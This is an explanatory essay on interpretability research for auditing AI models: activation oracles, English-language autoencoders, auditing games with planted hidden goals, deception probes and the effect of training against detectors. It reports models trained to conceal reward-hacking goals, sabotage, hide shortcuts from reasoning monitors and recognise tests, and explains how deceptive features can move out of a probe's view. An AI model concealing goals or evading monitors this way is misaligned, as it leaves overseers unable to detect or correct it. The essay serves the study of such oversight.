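Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models on about a million examples. Some examples asked about a hidden instruction, some asked yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the activation. An oracle receives each activation v at a placeholder word in its prompt, where its own activation h becomes

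h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, wherever it came from.

The oracles worked on tasks quite unlike their training. In one, researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Across all four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat earlier methods. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on a single processor, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

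Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information. An oracle can also build a false answer around the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could move scores by 10 points in either direction. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle explained the model's answer with an invented story about a memorable brand name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore put more weight on what a verbalizer mentions unprompted, which can include things no one would think to ask about, such as Claude mistaking an English speaker for a Russian.

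This weakness matters more for the ontology claim. Researchers can only ask an oracle about concepts they already have, and they can only train it on questions whose answers they already know. An oracle can therefore save people labour without giving them a way to discover concepts new to them.

### Concepts without words

A natural language autoencoder does not depend on anyone asking the right question, but its explanations have to be in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, they suggest that a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

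*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, gives some idea of how much a model can put into words. The researchers found a direction for each word in the vocabulary by measuring how much a small change in an activation affects the model's tendency to say that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. When they suppressed these directions, the model could still speak fluently and make sense of its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of the model's features lay outside this set of directions.

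That is encouraging for people who want to read a model's deliberate reasoning, because much of that reasoning seems to use concepts that have words. But the method finds only concepts that match a single token, so it cannot rule out that the reasoning also uses others. A very capable model might also do its most advanced work in the automatic part, much as a grandmaster may see a good move without being able to say why.

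Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts. They accept that ordinary words may be able to describe any concept at length, but think such descriptions would be too clumsy to reason with. Someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. They also argue that the gap between human and machine concepts won't close as models improve, because a system that surpasses people can do things that people don't yet know how to do.

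In their experiments, a new word is an extra entry in the model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers. They adjust only those numbers, using pairs of better and worse responses, until prompts containing the word produce the responses they want. They made words for the human concepts of length and variety, and one for the model's own concept of a good response. Using a new word also makes researchers less likely to assume that a machine's concept of, say, sentiment is the same as theirs.

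Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a word lets people refer to a concept without understanding it. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), therefore asked models to describe what their new words meant. One word was trained to produce wrong answers, starting from the numbers that represent the unrelated word "single". The model correctly described the new word as relating to incorrect answers, which shows that a model can sometimes describe in English what it has learned about a word from training. But the researchers had chosen the concept and already had words for it, so the experiment does not show that a model could explain an alien concept.

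Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what lies just beyond their unaided ability. The chess study fits this idea, since its students were grandmasters. People might need to learn several intermediate concepts before they could grasp one much further away, just as they learn algebra before calculus.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes that the model teach its user. Over a long conversation, the model would estimate what the user understands and adapt its explanations accordingly. Moshkovitz learned in a similar way when she used GPT-6 Astra to study the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. She could check each step of the argument herself, but someone learning about a model's intentions often could not check the model's explanations. The paper accepts that this approach sacrifices some completeness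 and is less suited to high-stakes work with possibly deceptive models. Agentic interpretability therefore answers the comprehension claim better in science than in safety.

### What the unexplained variance might contain

The autoencoders for Claude leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, and an alien concept could be in that part. Suppose familiar concepts account for 80 percent of the variance in a model's activations, and a concept humans have no words for accounts for the rest. A perfect description of the familiar part would explain as much variance as the best existing autoencoders without mentioning the other concept.

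The fraction of variance explained cannot show whether this is happening. Opus 4.6 had the lowest fraction of the three Claude models, but its autoencoder did best on four of five tests of how informative the explanations were. The unexplained part may be unimportant, or the tests may cover only what people already know how to ask about. The lower score also does not show that stronger models are harder to put into words, because the three autoencoders had different amounts of training. Comparing models of many sizes with equal autoencoder training would be a useful test of the ontology claim, since the unexplained fraction should grow if more capable models rely more on concepts that have no words.

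More training will not necessarily make the explanations more informative. Bazzani and Mossing had a model answer mathematics problems without writing out any steps, and checked whether the explanations mentioned a plausible method. The explanations did so more often early in training than later, although reconstruction kept improving. This may be because training replaces details that have little effect on the reconstruction error with details that reduce it more. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the explanations more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the explanations vague.

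Information can also be in layers or positions that the autoencoder never reads. Each of Anthropic's explanations describes one activation from one layer. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, it became better at reporting concepts that were clearest in the early layers. Covering every position is harder, because writing hundreds of tokens about each token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Averaging activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of tokens needed, but can hide something that appears at only one point.

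### Keeping up with new models

The method does better against the lag claim. Anthropic had a working autoencoder for Opus 4.6 before it released the model. The main stage of training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 processors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of explained variance. Since each verbalizer is made from the model it explains, the tool should become more capable as the models do.

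Checking the tool takes longer. Dingeto's audit appeared in July 2026, Denamganaï's in October, and Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations in November. By then Anthropic had used the method in the audits of several models. Developers can therefore have explanations of a new system in time for its release without knowing how far to trust them.

### Who checks the explainer

A verbalizer made from a copy of a deceptive model might be deceptive too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may still report honestly, because its training rewards it for conveying as much of the activation as possible. This is a reasonable hope for the parts of an explanation that the reconstructor uses. But the training may not penalise a false statement added to an otherwise informative description, so it offers little protection against one.

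Developers could use a different model as the explainer, probably a weaker one that they trust more. But *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that explanations often reflect the explaining model's knowledge of the world more than the target model's. The explainer could fail to report knowledge that only the target had. With a superhuman system, developers would have to choose between a copy that has the knowledge but may share the system's goals, and a safer model that may be unable to interpret the system's activations. The paper also showed that explainers can do well on a common type of test without access to the target's activations, so good results do not prove that an explainer is reading them.

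Dingeto proposes to change the target model instead. During its training, simple classifiers learn to predict chosen facts from its activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. A separate probe can then check what the verbalizer writes about them. This training made a small, 160-million-parameter language model only slightly worse at predicting text. Dingeto then edited explanations to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. This avoided about 87 percent of the drop in the score that the false claims would otherwise have caused. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent, close to chance, for a model without the extra training.

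This gives people an independent check on an AI explainer, but only for facts that someone chose before training. These could include signs of deception or of awareness of being tested, if developers had reliable examples to train on. For concepts nobody has thought of yet, developers would still depend on interventions such as the rhyme edit, which test an explanation by how they change what the model does.

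## Finding a hidden goal without understanding all the knowledge

Most of the methods so far try to describe as much of what a model represents as possible. Some defenders of interpretability think safety requires much less, because a system's goal may be far simpler than its knowledge. Someone who can't follow a chess master's moves can still tell that the master is trying to win. If researchers could identify an AI system's goals as easily, they could decide whether to trust it without understanding its strategies, and the comprehension claim would matter much less.

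The spectator has an advantage over researchers, because the rules define winning and players nearly always want to win. If someone had bribed the master to lose, the spectator would probably think a strong player was having a bad day. Yudkowsky argues in point 31 of his essay that a system that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive people, so they cannot determine its goal from its behaviour. Researchers would then have to look for the goal inside the system.

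### What the reply assumes

We can find a system's goal without understanding everything it knows only if the system represents that goal somewhere, in a compact form and in terms that people can recognise. AlphaZero nearly meets these conditions. Its network encodes a great deal about chess, but one of its outputs is a single number that is high when the network predicts a win, which anyone can understand. However, AlphaZero's developers built that output in, whereas a language model has no labelled place for its goals, if it has any.

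A system can also behave as if it had a purpose without representing one. A person may lock the door every night out of habit, without thinking about burglars. If a model's behaviour comes from thousands of habits, there may be no single place in the model where a researcher can find its goal.

Evidence that different networks form similar concepts only partly helps researchers identify a system's goal. Yudkowsky's point 21 is that reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to false predictions, but does not correct goals in the same way. Two systems could therefore have all the same beliefs about the world and opposite goals, so researchers can't infer a system's goal from its knowledge. But a system can only define its goal using concepts it has. If those concepts are close to human ones, people should be able to understand the goal once they find it.

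### Redirecting the search

Wentworth goes further and proposes replacing the goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he assumes that the system has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends, and that it plans with a general search process, which can work towards any target. Researchers would find both, then make the concept the target of the search.

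Path-finding programs already have a search of this kind. A standard method called A* gives each position in a maze the score

score = steps taken so far + estimated distance to the target

and explores the position with the lowest score next. The estimate can be the straight-line distance, which ignores the walls. Suppose position P is 4 steps from the start and 3 from the target in a straight line, while position Q is 2 steps from the start and 6 from the target. P scores 7 and Q scores 8, so the program explores P. If someone moves the target so that it is 6 from P and 1 from Q, the scores become 10 and 3, and the program explores Q. Nothing else in the program has to change.

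Critics commenting on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubt that trained networks work like this. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so much of its skill may lie in choosing which few to consider, and that skill may be specific to its old goal. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, could use its search for any goal, but the knowledge that makes it strong is about winning. If someone redirected it to keep as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless, and it would need new ways to judge which moves are promising.

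Wentworth responds that people can redirect their own search. One organiser he mentions had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas, among many other unrelated tasks. Wentworth would change only the system's outermost goal, so it could still set itself smaller goals along the way. His example is good evidence that a general system can pursue many different goals, but weaker evidence that the system stores its outermost goal in one place where researchers could replace it.

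The replacement goal also has to be the right one. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that a model may have only a fuzzy concept of what people care about, because its training never required more precision. A powerful search aimed at that concept could find plans that fit it but still go badly wrong. Wentworth does not think his proposal is robust enough for a superintelligence.

Detecting a bad goal is less demanding than specifying a better one, because developers who learn that a model is trying to deceive its users can simply stop using the model. Even incomplete tools could help, for instance by revealing that a model is thinking about how to make pathogens while it works on something unrelated.

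### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game" to test whether people could find a hidden goal in a language model. They trained a model to have such a goal, then asked four teams who did not know the goal to investigate the model.

The hidden goal was to exploit errors in reward models. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses during training, in place of human raters, and it can give high scores to responses that people don't want. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model in 2026, describe its training. In the first stage, the model learned from invented documents about a fictional study attributed to researchers at the University of Oxford. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the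 model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The preferences left out of the second stage help to distinguish a goal from a set of habits, because we would not expect a model that had learned only separate habits to act on preferences it had merely read about. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and held out five preferences. Training the model on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses also made it exploit the held-out preferences more. Training on high-scoring responses alone generalised less well. The same documents can therefore produce something like a general goal or something closer to a set of habits, depending on the training method.

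Three of the four teams had access to the original model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and looked for ways to elicit the goal from the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

The training data may have mattered more than the view of the model's internals. The sparse autoencoder in the original game was also trained on the invented documents. Later AI auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on such documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that a sparse autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

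Some methods needed neither the data nor the internals. A chat model learns to conceal its goal when it answers as the assistant, but researchers can also make it write the user's messages, or continue a passage that describes the assistant from outside. Marks and colleagues found that the user's messages revealed something about the reward models' preferences in 1.2 percent of samples, and the outside descriptions in 11.4 percent. At 11.4 percent, the chance that 20 independent samples include at least one revealing answer is

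1 − 0.886²⁰ ≈ 91 percent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried both techniques. The techniques worked at first, but almost never after the researchers trained their model to resist questioning. An audit that relies on such slips may fail on a model that has learned to hide its goal more thoroughly.

### The game with AI auditors

People can play the game only once, because they then know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave an AI auditor tools for talking to the model, examining its internals and searching its training data. The auditor found the goal in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and combining the findings of many attempts raised the success rate to 42 percent. The researchers had also used this game while developing the auditor, so these figures may be too optimistic.

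In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested auditors that had no access to the training data. The auditors were all Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original experiment. Some had a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, and others had a sparse autoencoder. Both tools were trained on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. To succeed, an auditor had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviour exploited errors in reward models.

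Anthropic reports that auditors succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3 percent without them. In a typical success, the auditor provoked one of the odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read explanations describing it as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, even when auditors also had the training data. These autoencoders had latents for individual preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the preferences.

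The English explanations helped auditors connect a behaviour to its cause, but did not help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours. This supports the idea that a goal can be easier to find than everything that follows from it. But at least 85 percent of the attempts still failed, and Anthropic describes the game as a toy model of the real problem.

The successes might not have come from reading activations. The verbalizer was a copy of the model being examined, so it had the same knowledge of the Oxford study and might have mentioned reward models whatever activation it received. Results from different layers are some evidence against this. When the verbalizer read a layer just before the middle of the model, its explanations mentioned reward models and sometimes named the Oxford study. When it read a layer two thirds of the way through, its explanations mentioned neither, although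 they often mentioned particular preferences. If background knowledge alone explained the successes, the layer should have made little difference.

However, the researchers had a reason to choose the layer that worked, because earlier research on the same model had found a relevant feature there. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know where to look and might have to try many layers.

Auditors sometimes did worse when they could search more of the training data. Those who could search only the text from the first stage often looked for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Those who could also search the data from later training wrongly assumed that the problem had started there. The documents made the game easier than a real audit might be, since a goal that develops by accident may have no document that describes it.

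### Other planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers trained models to show each behaviour in four ways, which produced 56 models, and taught them all not to confess. An AI auditor then investigated each model and could submit up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

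With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded about 37 percent of the time. The best tools raised this to more than 50 percent without examining the models' internals. In these tools, a second AI model wrote varied prompts that got the model under study to write a user's messages or continue plain text. For example, one model praised researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the auditor had it write users' messages, some were from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor sent these messages back to the model, noticed the change in tone and identified the behaviour.

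Tools that read activations had mixed results. In one group of models, activation oracles raised the success rate for detecting opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 percent, but their answers were sometimes too general to help. Sparse autoencoders occasionally pointed directly to a behaviour, though auditors had to pick out the relevant latents from a long list. Even when a tool's output identified the behaviour, auditors often followed a false lead or dismissed the output as incidental.

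Models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. The original game also used documents, which is a reason for caution about its result. Such documents describe the model's behaviour in English, and an auditor may be able to recover that description. A goal that a model picks up from being rewarded might not come with such a description.

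In January 2026, Anthropic tested a more dangerous kind of behaviour by training three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or damaging code. The auditors, who did not know which models these were, caught all three and cleared two harmless ones. But the sabotaging models had not learned to hide their sabotage or evade an audit, so the test is weak evidence about models that have learned to do so.

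### Probes for deception

Audits take too much work to repeat for every response, but a probe needs little enough compute to run all the time. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B, then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones.

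These are strong results outside the training examples, but even a 1 percent rate of false alarms can be a problem if deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive:

| Among a million responses | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 to 99 |
| Honest | 999,900 | about 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 100 would be real. That may be acceptable if investigators want to know whether a model ever deceives people, because they can examine a sample of the alarms. But the alarms would be a poor basis for blocking responses automatically. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the probes were promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

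Probes also do worse on some kinds of lies. Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues tested several lie detectors, including probes, on a broader collection of lies. The detectors systematically missed certain kinds, especially lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone, which are the ones people most need a detector for. The truth probes that missed sycophantic lies had a similar gap.

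Deception may not be one recognisable kind of thought. Suppose a system works out that its user would object to a plan, that users act on what they read, and that a shorter report would mention fewer details. An honest assistant might have any of these thoughts, but together they can lead to a misleading report. A probe trained on blatant lies might not respond to any of the thoughts, although it might still respond when the system writes the report.

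### Goals that nobody planted

In all these experiments, researchers planted a goal or behaviour that they could describe in English, so they knew what counted as success and sometimes which part of the model to examine. An auditor of a new model knows neither, and cannot tell whether an unsuccessful search means that the model has no hidden goal.

Even a planted goal can be hard to recognise in the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard sparse autoencoder to look for one in their Llama model. They found a latent that responded when the model added unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It also responded to the documents about the Oxford study, so it seemed to connect the different behaviours. But in the original Llama, the same latent responded mainly to technical text, including chemical terms. The researchers already knew the planted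 goal when they found this latent among the 20 that were most active just before the model's replies. They say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

If a model's behaviour comes from many separate habits, there may be no such latent to find, but the model could still be dangerous. For example, an assistant might have separate habits of agreeing with its user, leaving out bad news and reporting that tasks are finished. Together these habits could mislead a company as badly as an intention to deceive it would. Investigators searching for a single motive would find nothing, and would have to discover each habit individually.

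A goal defined in alien concepts would bring back the translation problem. Suppose an electronic nose controls a factory's ventilation and has learned to keep the air close to some pattern across its sensors. Researchers might find where the system stores the pattern, and even change it, without knowing what kind of air matches it or whether the goal is safe.

In point 23, Yudkowsky argues that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being shut down, since "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". This suggests a partial answer. A system with an incomprehensible goal may still have familiar intermediate aims, such as staying switched on or misleading its supervisors, and researchers could look for those without understanding the final goal. This is probably the best version of the reply, because it requires only a few concepts that people already have and that a system dealing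 with people is likely to need. It does not cover harm that a system causes as a side effect, without planning to resist or mislead anyone. It could also miss a method of resisting control that people have not thought of.

### Training against a detector

A detector that works well creates a temptation to train the model until the alarms stop. Point 27 of "AGI Ruin" is that this partly favours thoughts that are better aligned with what people want and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Developers who add a detector to training would minimise something like

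errors on the task + λ · detector score

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two numbers in an activation, and a deceptive intention appears there as (3, 0). The model can lower the score by losing the intention, which gives (0, 0). But it can also move the intention to (0, 3), where later layers can still use it and the probe cannot see it. The score is zero in both cases, so the penalty does not favour the honest solution. If deception also helps the model to do well on the task, training will favour (0, 3).

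There is recent evidence of a similar effect in written reasoning, the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

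If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

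The result may not carry over fully to activations. A model can take a shortcut without writing about it, but any information it acts on must be somewhere in its activations, so a new probe might find it. However, researchers would need examples of the behaviour to train that probe, and by then the model would be better at producing behaviour that their existing detector misses.

Developers can avoid the most direct version of this problem by keeping detectors out of training and using them only for audits. This weakens the pressure that Yudkowsky describes but does not remove it. If developers discard every model that fails an audit and train another, they are still selecting for models that pass. How much this matters depends on how common hidden goals are. Suppose 10 percent of newly trained models have one, and the audit catches 90 percent of those without any false alarms. The share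 of passing models that still have a hidden goal would be

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10) ≈ 1.1 percent

The audit would have made a hidden goal about nine times less likely. But if 99 percent of new models had hidden goals, 91 percent of the models that passed the same audit would still have one. If developers kept changing their training methods until a model passed, they might gradually find methods that produce goals the audit cannot detect.

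A safer response to an alarm is to find out where the goal came from and remove the cause. Anthropic's researchers did something like this when explanations of Claude's activations led them to the faulty training examples behind its Russian answers. They could correct those examples without penalising the activations. A probe that only detects deception would not point developers to the cause. The auditors in Marks and colleagues' game had to find the reason for the model's odd behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. This is more useful for repairing a model than finding the behaviour alone, but also much harder.

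## Limiting the goal to human-level systems

Finding a hidden goal and its cause is difficult with the models of 2026 and may be impossible with a system far beyond human ability. Some defenders of interpretability reply that people will never need to do this with such a system. They argue that people only need tools that work on systems near human level, which can then help them understand and control more capable successors. If this works, there could be a safe way to build superhuman systems even if the comprehension and ontology claims are both true of them.

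### From one system to the next

The reply describes a sequence of steps, each of which assumes something that could turn out to be false:

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Researchers examine a system near human level for serious problems | The system's concepts are still readable, and the tools are ready in time |
| Developers remove any problem they find | Knowing about a problem helps them fix its cause |
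| The system studies a slightly stronger successor | It is good at this research and reports its results honestly |
| The successor passes the check and studies the next system | Errors do not build up, and developers wait for each check |

Olah's curve would support the first assumption, but the evidence for the curve is thin. The last assumption is demanding because small risks add up. If each check is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that ten checks in a row are right is

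0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent

If each check is 99 percent reliable, the chance that ten independent checks all succeed is about 90 percent. Real errors are probably not independent, since a system with an unnoticed flaw may overlook the same flaw in its successor. Better tools at each step would raise the chance of success.

Anthropic already relies on a weaker version of this reasoning. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment (goals or tendencies their developers did not intend) that affects their behaviour everywhere and that the company has missed. One supporting claim is that experience with earlier models makes this unlikely in newer ones. But the company also lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. After such a change, a good record for earlier models would be weak evidence about the next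 one.

### Amodei's race

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave this plan a timetable in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem with further training, and scan it again. (Repeating this until the scan is clean could teach models to pass the scan, as with any detector.)

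Amodei, who believes in interpretability, said he would bet strongly that it would reach this point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. His dates imply the lag claim, because the tools would come three to nine years too late.

He therefore called for faster research and set Anthropic the nearer goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wanted more time for this work. If export controls on chips gave democracies a lead of one or two years over China, they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

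Amodei's optimism came from recent progress. Within a year, researchers had learned to identify millions of concepts in a model, and they could now trace some of its reasoning. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, out of perhaps a billion or more. That would be about 3 percent, but the share may be lower, because most of the latents in the largest autoencoder for that model were dead. Excluding them leaves about 12 million, or roughly 1 percent.

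### Google DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

Neel Nanda, who worked on the network that adds modulo 113 and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has become less hopeful. In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, he told Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Wiblin summarises Nanda's view as seeing no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

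A deceptive model can fake its outputs much more easily than its internal activity, so a common argument for interpretability is that a reliable check has to examine the model's internals. But interpretability tools are not reliable either, because they miss features, a capable model might learn to evade them, and researchers have no ground truth for what a model is computing. A search that finds no deception therefore proves little.

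Unreliable tools can still be useful together. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning catches 80 percent of bad actions, and a probe catches half of those the monitor misses. Together they catch 90 percent. If the probe instead misses every case the monitor misses, the total stays at 80 percent. The value of an internal method therefore depends on both its accuracy and how much its mistakes differ from those of other methods.

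In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on current models. The team calls these measurable problems proxy tasks because they stand in for problems with future systems that nobody can study yet.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in the model, because it had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the tests ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 percent.

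This is good evidence that a simple internal method can make a test work again after it has stopped working. Nanda adds, more bluntly, that a single subtraction worked and that the field's earlier efforts towards near-complete understanding were useless for this problem.

The 8 percent figure is less certain than it looks because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness and may have changed other things.

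The example also supports working on systems near the capability level that matters. Nanda notes that researchers could not have studied this problem a year earlier, because models were not yet good enough at recognising tests. Some dangers may become visible only in fairly capable systems, which leaves little time to deal with them before stronger systems arrive.

Some critics doubt that the new strategy is a complete plan. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* points out that full understanding could in principle guarantee that an AI system reports its beliefs honestly, while pragmatic work may only strengthen other people's strategies. Nanda accepts that interpretability is "not a silver bullet". Others object that important discoveries are hard to justify in advance, so researchers who demand a measurable benefit may never make them. Nanda's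 team still allows curiosity-driven work, but aims to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything testable.

### Gao's defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse models, defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He was giving his own opinion, not OpenAI's.

His first reason is that understanding a mechanism can distinguish between explanations that look the same from outside. He compares this to debugging software. A programmer can print a few values and guess at the problem, or use a debugger to see what the program is doing. The debugger often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. His second reason is that future systems will probably differ greatly from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

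Gao also argues that the ambitious programme has ways to measure progress. One demanding test replaces a model's activations with activations simulated from written explanations, then checks whether the model still performs well. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers start with weaker ones and try to work up. The zero scores show that these tests are hard to cheat, but also that existing methods are far from passing them.

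Gao's evidence of progress is a comparison with a 2022 study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". That study's explanation needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the perceptrons. Gao's team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, they trained new models to be simple inside, while the 2022 team worked with GPT-2 as it was. Gao acknowledges the difference but guesses that his methods will extend to existing models.

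Gao suggests an interpretable GPT-1 as the next milestone. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, so the target was already seven years behind the frontier. He answers that reaching it would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. This is a reasonable way to do science, but it would have to go much faster than AI development to catch up.

One commenter on Gao's post doubts that the aim of full understanding makes sense. The commenter argues that a person cannot hold all of a large model's detail in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If Gao would settle for a well-supported answer, the commenter sees little difference between his approach and the pragmatic one. Another commenter replies that pragmatic methods can achieve less, because using them to correct models encourages models to evade them,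 while full understanding might let developers fix the underlying problem. The second commenter thinks a promising approach may need ten years and a great deal of AI labour, so this defence of the research fits poorly with Amodei's dates.

### How long models wait for analysis

One way to test the lag claim is to compare the date of a model's release with the date when researchers published an analysis of its internals:

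| Model | Release | Published analysis | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Maps of its attention, April 2019 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | The name-choosing circuit, November 2022 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A sparse autoencoder, June 2024 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | Sparse autoencoders, May 2024 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | Circuits for selected prompts, March 2025 | 4 |
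| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Steering in an audit before release | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Several methods in an audit before release | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected users | Several methods in an audit before release | 0 |

The simplest version of the lag claim, that tools reach a model only after newer models have replaced it, is false for these recent Claude models, which Anthropic examined before release. The table has two rows for GPT-2 because the delay depends heavily on what counts as an analysis. Attention maps took two months and explained little, while a detailed account of one small behaviour took nearly four years. No model in the table has been completely explained, so the delay before a complete explanation is still growing for all of them.

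The zeros also apply only to a company examining its own models. Outsiders usually lack the weights and depend on what the company publishes. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei, who conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei gave this as a reason to place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

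Having a tool for a model is different from understanding the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the method that finds a direction for each word a model is disposed to output. The original averaged over many positions in text, some of which added a lot of noise. The new version groups similar activations, fits each group separately and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. Anyone can use it on a public website to read many of the intermediate concepts in the open model Qwen3.6-27B, but they still have to work out what the model does with those concepts. The improvement also shows that some readings from the older version were less reliable than they could have been.

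Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. This can happen even while the tools improve and the delays shrink. Suppose researchers have identified 30 million of one model's billion features, and later identify a billion of a successor's 10 billion. Their share has risen from 3 to 10 percent, but the number of unidentified features has risen from 970 million to 9 billion. That increase matters to someone who wants full understanding, but much less to someone who needs only one feature and can find it.

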